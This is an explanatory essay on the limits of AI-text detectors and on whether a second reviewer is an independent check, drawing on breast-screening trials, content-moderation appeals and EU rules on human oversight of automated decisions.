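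Much depends on whether the company's rate applies to this kind of writing. A general claim of accuracy doesn't answer that, as the linguist Emily Bender explains in *Pangram is not an oracle* (2026), because accuracy depends on the mix of texts in the test. A program that calls every text synthetic would be 90% accurate on a test set that was 90% synthetic, while wrongly flagging every human-written text in it. Readers need to know both how often a detector misses synthetic text and how often it flags human writing, but Bender gives examples of Pangram's website reporting only one of these rates at a time. On one page, Pangram reports that it caught 998 of 1,000 texts by a Google model, and on another that it wrongly flagged none of 25,996 student essays.

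Bender distrusts the second result because, in her field, a perfect score often points to a fault in the test, such as test texts that were also in the training data. Even if the result is sound for student essays, it may not apply to literary short stories. She also objects to a Pangram article headlined "AI is Writing Prize-Winning Fiction", because its only evidence is Pangram's own scores.

Detectors have failed badly on particular groups before. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* describes a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 essays by people learning English. The same detectors were nearly perfect on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. Newer detectors may have fixed much of this. Isley and colleagues found no sign that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants more often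 than Americans. But anyone using Pangram's score against Kundizeza would need a comparable check on pre-2022 stories by African writers.

Bender sees the Caine Prize dispute as part of a longer history in which people have demanded impossible standards of proof from Black authors. A low average error rate wouldn't address this complaint, because accusers choose whom to test. If they are more willing to run a Zimbabwean winner's story through a detector than an English winner's, Black authors will face more false accusations even if the detector's error rate is the same for everyone.

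An expert interviewed by the Reuters Institute thinks that tools like Pangram can give a good estimate of how much of a newsroom's output is AI-generated, but is "extremely worried" about their use in individual cases. A few mistakes among thousands of articles barely change the estimate, but a single false flag could lead to a reporter losing their job.

### A flag that may not have mattered

The ghostwriter Sally McGraw sent a prospective client a writing sample, hoping to develop a full book proposal. The client replied that several AI detectors had flagged it. McGraw, who has written non-fiction professionally for more than 20 years, told the client she had written it all herself, but didn't press the point because the job was minor. The client paid for the sample and hired someone else.

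McGraw believes the flags are why she didn't get the job. The client told NPR that the flags weren't the determining factor and that she had chosen the other writer for experience and fit. Both could be sincere. The client may have preferred the other writer all along, or the flags may have made McGraw's experience seem less impressive, and the client may not know which. Notes on each candidate from before she ran the detectors would have been better evidence than her memory.

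McGraw now avoids em dashes and sometimes leaves out commas, hoping that the inconsistency will make her prose look human. Alex Kirshner wrote in Slate, as quoted by The Week, that he runs his work through the detector Pangram before publication and rewrites sentences so that they pass. People who submit AI text can do the same. If both groups revise until they pass, a clean score will mostly be evidence that the author ran a detector before submitting.

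### What the safeguards can do

Reading a story before seeing the score keeps the score from influencing the editor's opinion of its quality. It helps less with judging authorship, because most people are poor at recognizing AI-written text unaided. A better reason to read first may be that fewer stories then need testing. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a magazine that screens 1,000 human-written stories wrongly casts suspicion on about 10 authors. If its editors first choose 30 of those stories on merit and test only those, the expected number falls to 0.3.

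If a magazine uses a detector because it can't read every submission, the shortlist won't help. The magazine could instead read unflagged stories first, so that honest authors whose stories were flagged would wait longer but wouldn't be rejected automatically. If it never gets to the flagged stories, it has in effect rejected them.

Asking for drafts gives an editor evidence beyond the finished text. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) recommends combining detector results with other information, and suggests that teachers compare take-home essays with work written in class. An editor can't supervise a novelist, but can ask for notes and a document's revision history, look at stories the author published before ChatGPT, or ask the author why a scene changed.

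Drafts are not conclusive evidence of whether an author used AI. Suppose an editor asks for drafts from 100 honest authors and 100 who used AI. Seventy of the honest authors have kept theirs, and 20 of the AI users can produce convincing ones, perhaps with a model's help. If the editor rejects everyone without drafts, 80 AI users are rejected, but so are 30 honest authors. Drafts are more useful for clearing someone than for proving guilt. A magazine could make them more useful by telling authors in its submission guidelines to keep them.

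A right of reply lets authors offer this evidence. The Authors Guild wants publishers to disclose how they use detectors and give authors "a fair and full opportunity to defend themselves". It also says a publisher should never cancel a contract based only on a detector or an accusation, and that doing so would be a material breach.

LessWrong had some ways to contest a rejection before it extended the rule. According to an older post, *[New] Rejected Content Section*, the forum publishes the submissions it rejects, usually with reasons, and invites people to look for mistakes. An author can message the moderators or raise the case in a public thread. Publishing rejections helps other people see patterns that an individual author couldn't, such as a run of rejected posts by non-native speakers. But it also publicly displays an author's post with a label that may be wrong.

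An author's reply needs to contain something that could change the editor's mind. McGraw and Kundizeza both said "I wrote it myself", but someone who had used a chatbot would say the same. If the editor treats the score as decisive unless the author can disprove it, an honest author without drafts has no real defence. The editor should decide in advance what evidence would be enough, and have someone who can reverse the decision review that evidence.

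Clarke, who prefers to avoid the argument, told NPR that "submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation." This protects an author's reputation, and a magazine that turns down most of its submissions doesn't owe each author a reason. But if a private rejection is based on a false flag, the author can't correct it. If the magazine keeps using the same detector, it may reject that author's next story for the same reason, without the author or the editors learning of the mistake.

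## Whether a second reviewer is an independent check

A magazine could catch some of a detector's false flags by asking a second editor to read each story before rejecting it. But if the second editor also sees the detector's score, both editors may judge the prose flat because of the same number, and the second reading would then miss the first editor's mistake.

### The arithmetic of two opinions

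Suppose each reviewer wrongly accepts a bad flag with probability *p* = 0.2. If their mistakes are unrelated, both accept it with probability *p*² = 0.04. A site that removes a post only when both reviewers accept the flag would then act on 4% of its bad flags instead of 20%.

If the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, the chance is higher. The correlation *r* between their errors runs from 0, when the mistakes are unrelated, to 1, when both reviewers always make the same ones. To include it, count a mistake as 1 and a correct verdict as 0. Each reviewer's errors then have a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and the covariance between them is *r* times that. The covariance is also the chance that both are wrong, minus *p*². Therefore:

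chance that both accept a bad flag = *p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

| Correlation (*p* = 0.2) | Both accept the bad flag | First reviewer's mistakes that the second catches | Bad flags on which they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% | 68% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% | 84% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 100% |

Agreement rises down the table even though neither reviewer gets any better. A manager who measures quality by agreement would prefer the bottom row, where the second reviewer is useless.

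Two reviewers' errors are somewhat correlated even when neither sees the score or the other's verdict, because some posts are hard for everyone. Suppose half of the bad flags are easy and half are hard, and reviewers accept 5% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones. Each reviewer still accepts 20% overall, but they both accept the same 6.25% of bad flags, a correlation of about 0.14.

A displayed score plausibly adds to this, since a 0.95 beside a harmless joke pushes both reviewers in the same direction. No published study seems to have measured how much it adds among moderators. Shared instructions can have the same effect. In one case, two reviewers mistook a news report for praise of a dangerous organisation. The Oversight Board found the mistake understandable because Meta's rules and internal guidance defined praise so broadly. Meta also told the Board that it removes content by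 default when a user's intention is unclear. Two reviewers who follow that instruction will make the same mistake on the same ambiguous post.

Requiring agreement also lets more real violations through, because either reviewer can block a removal. If each reviewer independently misses 10% of violations, 19% stay up. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 14.5% stay up, so shared mistakes do less harm here than independent ones. Many breast screening programmes send disagreements to a third person or a panel, rather than settling them with a fixed rule that favours one type of error.

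### Which decisions get a second look

Reviewing everything twice roughly doubles the reviewing hours, so most sites have to choose which decisions to review twice. Suppose a site's first reviewers have accepted 200 of 1,000 incorrect flags and removed the posts. Suppose also that the second reviewers are equally accurate and the cases they see are no harder than average.

| What gets a second review | Wrongful removals reviewed | Corrected if *r* = 0 | Corrected if *r* = 0.5 |
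|---|---|---|---|
| Every removal | 200 | 160 | 80 |
| Only cases where the first reviewer overruled the flag | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A random 5% of removals | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Appeals, if 30% of authors appeal | 60 | 48 | 24 |

A second reviewer who sees only the post has the best chance of being close to the *r* = 0 column. One who also sees the score or the first verdict may be closer to the last column, although its *r* of 0.5 is only an assumption.

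If the first verdict is hidden, the second reviewer may miss something useful that the first reviewer noticed. For example, a note that a threat is a line from a film could prevent a mistake. A site can still share such notes by showing them only after the second reviewer has recorded a provisional verdict.

Reviewing only overruled flags can't correct a wrongful removal, but it can rescue a correct flag that a moderator dismissed.

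Random audits correct very few posts, but they let a site estimate its error rate. That estimate depends on what the auditors see. In the example, auditors whose errors correlate with the first reviewers' at 0.5 find 4 of the 10 wrongful removals in their sample, so the site would report less than half of its true error rate.

Appeals come from authors who care enough to complain, and they can supply new context. A new reviewer also has no earlier verdict to defend. But if the screen shows "removed for hate speech, score 0.93", the new reviewer starts with much the same information as the first.

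### What happens when the second reader sees the first verdict

The best evidence on these designs comes from breast screening, where two specialists often read the same mammogram (a breast X-ray) and each decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms, each read by two specialists who didn't know each other's verdict. The first readers' recalls led to 616 cancer diagnoses. The second readers recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer and 530 didn't.

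English screening centres differ in whether the second reader can see the first reader's verdict. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, compared the two practices using records of 1.1 million women. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman attending her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if the verdict was visible and 69.8% if it wasn't. When the first reader had cleared the woman, the second reader recalled her about 2.3% of the time, whether or not the verdict was visible.

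So the second readers seem to have sometimes followed the first readers in flagging a problem, but not in finding none. If moderators behave similarly, a visible decision to remove a post would sway a second reviewer more than a decision to keep it.

When a second reader copies the first reader's recall, the case can also miss arbitration. These centres sent disagreements to a third reader or a group for the final decision. Across all screenings, second readers disagreed with about 386 of every 1,000 recalls when they couldn't see the first verdict, and with 330 when they could. About 56 fewer cases per 1,000 would therefore have reached arbitration as disagreements, though some centres also arbitrated recalls that both readers supported.

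Hiding the first reader's verdict from the second reader was associated with slightly better decisions. Of the women recalled after arbitration, 22.1% had cancer where the verdict was hidden and 20.6% where it was visible, with no clear difference in the share of cancers found. But centres chose whether to hide the verdict, and first readers also recalled fewer women at centres that hid it. Some of the benefit may therefore come from differences between centres.

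The result also depends on how disagreements are settled. Cooper and colleagues describe a Dutch programme that recalled every woman on whom the readers differed. Hiding the first reader's verdict from the second raised the share of cancers that screening found from 75.5% to 83.1%, but false alarms rose from 2.2% to 2.6% of women. A site that removes a post when either reviewer objects should expect an independent second reviewer to have a similar effect, catching more violations but also removing more acceptable posts. A site that has a third person settle disputes has a better chance of reducing wrongful removals.

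### Letting a score choose who gets two readers

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the Swedish MASAI trial, which used AI to decide which mammograms needed a second reader. Software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

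The second readers in the AI group were not independent, because they saw the risk score and the first reader's verdict. Radiologists had to look at the image before the software marked suspicious areas, but they knew the score from the start. The researchers showed the score first because they hoped "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected low scores to reduce false alarms and high scores to reduce missed cancers. They also told radiologists to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the alarm was obviously false.

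In an early analysis of about 80,000 women, the AI group needed 44.3% fewer readings than the other group. Mammograms with a score of 10 made up about 7% of the total but contained 208 of the 244 cancers that the AI group's radiologists found. In each group, 1.5% of women had a false alarm.

That analysis did not show how many cancers a single radiologist might have missed after seeing a low score. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, which address this by counting interval cancers. These are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

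| Among about 106,000 women | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers could easily be chance. The data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more, which met the trial's standard for being no worse. The increase in cancers found at screening was statistically clear. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives the full trial's detection rates as 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without.

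This is strong evidence that a good score can direct second readings to the cases that need them. It's much weaker evidence for showing reviewers the score, because the trial had no group in which the score directed second readings but was hidden from radiologists. Second readers in the comparison group could see the first reader's verdict, so the trial also can't show whether hiding that verdict would have worked better still.

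A moderation team that copied the design would also need a substitute for interval cancers, because a missed threat in a private group may never come to anyone's attention, whereas a missed tumour often becomes apparent later. Random checks of low-scoring posts would be a partial substitute. Lång and colleagues also warn that radiologists could rely too much on the AI as they get used to it.

### When the second opinion comes from the AI

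The AI could instead be the second reader. It is more independent than a person who has seen the first verdict, provided the first reader hasn't seen the AI's answer. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested this on past mammograms from two London centres. They kept the first reader's original verdict, replaced the second reader's with an AI's, and asked pairs of specialists to arbitrate under each centre's usual rules.

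The number of human readings fell by 46%, after allowing for images that the AI couldn't handle, but arbitrations rose by 53% because independent opinions produce disagreements that someone has to settle. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* found a similar trade-off, with 46.4% fewer initial readings and 60.3% more arbitration readings.

The arbitrators in London were good at dismissing false alarms, but they also overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or would develop it before or at their next screening. When a human reader was paired with the AI, the share of cancers flagged among those that would later appear between screenings fell from 32.4% before arbitration to 8.8% after it. With two human readers, it fell from 15.4% to 5.9%.

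The arbitrators' mistakes were partly understandable. The AI had marked the wrong place for 36 of the 84 women whose cancers experts had located, and arbitrators could compare many of the images with earlier ones. Still, an independent opinion can improve a decision only if the person settling the dispute can recognise when that opinion is right. A single reviewer facing a late score had the same difficulty.

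*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the GEMINI study, in which human readers reached their verdict, including any arbitration, without seeing the AI's output. If they cleared a woman whom the AI would have recalled, two or three senior readers reviewed her case with the AI's marks. A magazine could similarly have two editors choose a story before anyone runs the detector, then ask a senior editor to examine the story if the detector flags it. The senior editor would know that the flag had not influenced the earlier verdicts. That editor would probably also need the author's drafts.

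### Second reviews in moderation

Platforms publish little about how often two moderators agree when neither knows the other's verdict. The largest figures come from appeals. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users in the EU contested through platforms' own complaint systems in two years.

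To estimate from the reversal rate how many contested decisions were wrong, we need to know how independent the appeal reviewers are. Suppose they never restore a post that breaks the rules. If they are independent and catch 80% of mistakes, a 30% reversal rate means that about 38% of the contested decisions were wrong. If they share many of the first reviewers' errors and catch only 40%, the same rate means that 75% were wrong and that most of those mistakes remain after appeal.

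It isn't always clear that a person reviews an appeal. Vargas Penagos (2025), in *Platforms on the hook?*, found that Meta's first reports under the EU rules left it uncertain whether software or people handled appeals.

In May 2023, a small Pakistani news outlet posted a ten-minute video of a politician addressing parliament. He said the country would not heal until public officials, including generals, were hanged, and he counted himself among the guilty. According to the Oversight Board's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024), Meta's automated systems reported the post 45 times between June and September, but human reviewers looked at only two of those reports. One reviewer found no violation, and the other decided the post broke the rule against inciting violence.

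The post stayed up because the outlet's account was in cross-check, a Meta programme that gives certain accounts an extra review. Meta's policy and subject experts then concluded that the speech was political exaggeration and that the outlet was reporting it, which the rules allow. The Oversight Board agreed in April 2024.

Automated systems were reacting to the same video each time, so the 45 reports were not independent opinions. The reviewers' disagreement was more informative because it suggested that the case was hard. But the Oversight Board says the post got extra review because the account was in cross-check, not because the reviewers disagreed. If a news outlet outside that programme had posted the video, the second reviewer's decision might have been enough to remove it.

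The experts also considered the whole speech, the political crisis around it and the outlet's history, an advantage that a third ordinary reviewer would have lacked. Meta told the Board that reviewers working at scale find it difficult to distinguish real threats from rhetoric.

Repeated agreement can be just as misleading. The Oversight Board's *New Decision Highlights Lack of Clarity Around Rules on Content* describes a case about an accusation of blasphemy in which users reported a post several times. Meta kept the post up after human reviews and after closing some reports automatically. Another system later flagged it as likely to go viral, and Meta's experts removed it. Counting each closed report as an independent review would have made the original decision look much more reliable than it was.

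### What EU law requires

Several EU laws require human involvement in automated decisions, but they differ in whether the person has to form a separate judgement.

| Rule | Does it cover moderation? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | No | 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | Yes, for complaints, except on small platforms | August 2023 for the first of the largest platforms, February 2024 for others |
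| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Probably, if a decision has legal or similarly significant effects | May 2018 |

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. This duty was due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed it. Vargas Penagos explains that the Act's high-risk rules don't cover content moderation, though the European Commission could add it to the list of high-risk uses.

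Awareness is a weak safeguard, given Green's evidence that automation bias survives training and explicit warnings. The same article has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Because of the word "separately", this rule comes closer than any other in the three laws to requiring an independent look. But both people will know that the system proposed the match, and the article doesn't require anyone to hide the system's score from them or the first person's verdict from the second. EU or national law can also waive the two-person rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

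The Digital Services Act lets a platform remove a post without human review. If a user complains, Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide the complaint "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not by automated means alone. Vargas Penagos notes that many arrangements could satisfy this, from trained moderators to a court-like body such as the Oversight Board. Article 20(6) doesn't require the reviewer to be new to the case or to read the post before seeing the flag, so a platform that wants an independent review has to add those conditions itself.

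It also does not help most people who deal with editors. The Act covers platforms that publish what users upload, so it does not cover a magazine choosing among manuscripts. It may not cover a newspaper's comment section either, because its preamble gives that as an example of a feature that can be ancillary to the main service.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company might try to avoid this restriction by having an employee approve each result. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated credit scores, and banks used them to decide whether to lend. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it.

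A person's presence isn't enough under this test, because it looks at the score's influence. If moderators confirm almost every flag and would have judged many of the posts differently without it, the score arguably determines the decision. The SCHUFA judgment concerned credit, but Vargas Penagos argues that Article 22 extends to moderation. He also points to an exception for automated decisions that EU law authorises with suitable safeguards, and he reads the Digital Services Act as providing both the authorisation and the safeguards. On that reading, a platform can still remove posts automatically, and the user's protection is the complaint system with its qualified supervisor.

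Two narrower laws have similar limits. The Copyright Directive requires human review when a user contests a blocked upload, and the terrorist content regulation calls for "human oversight and verification" of technical tools. Neither provision requires the reviewer to make a judgment before seeing the software's decision.

Users who lose a complaint can go to an outside body, which at least has no earlier verdict of its own to defend. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes one such body, which handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, including disputes over posts that a platform left up. Pingen's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that such bodies have reviewed more than 1,800 cases. This figure covers only some of the disputes they handle.
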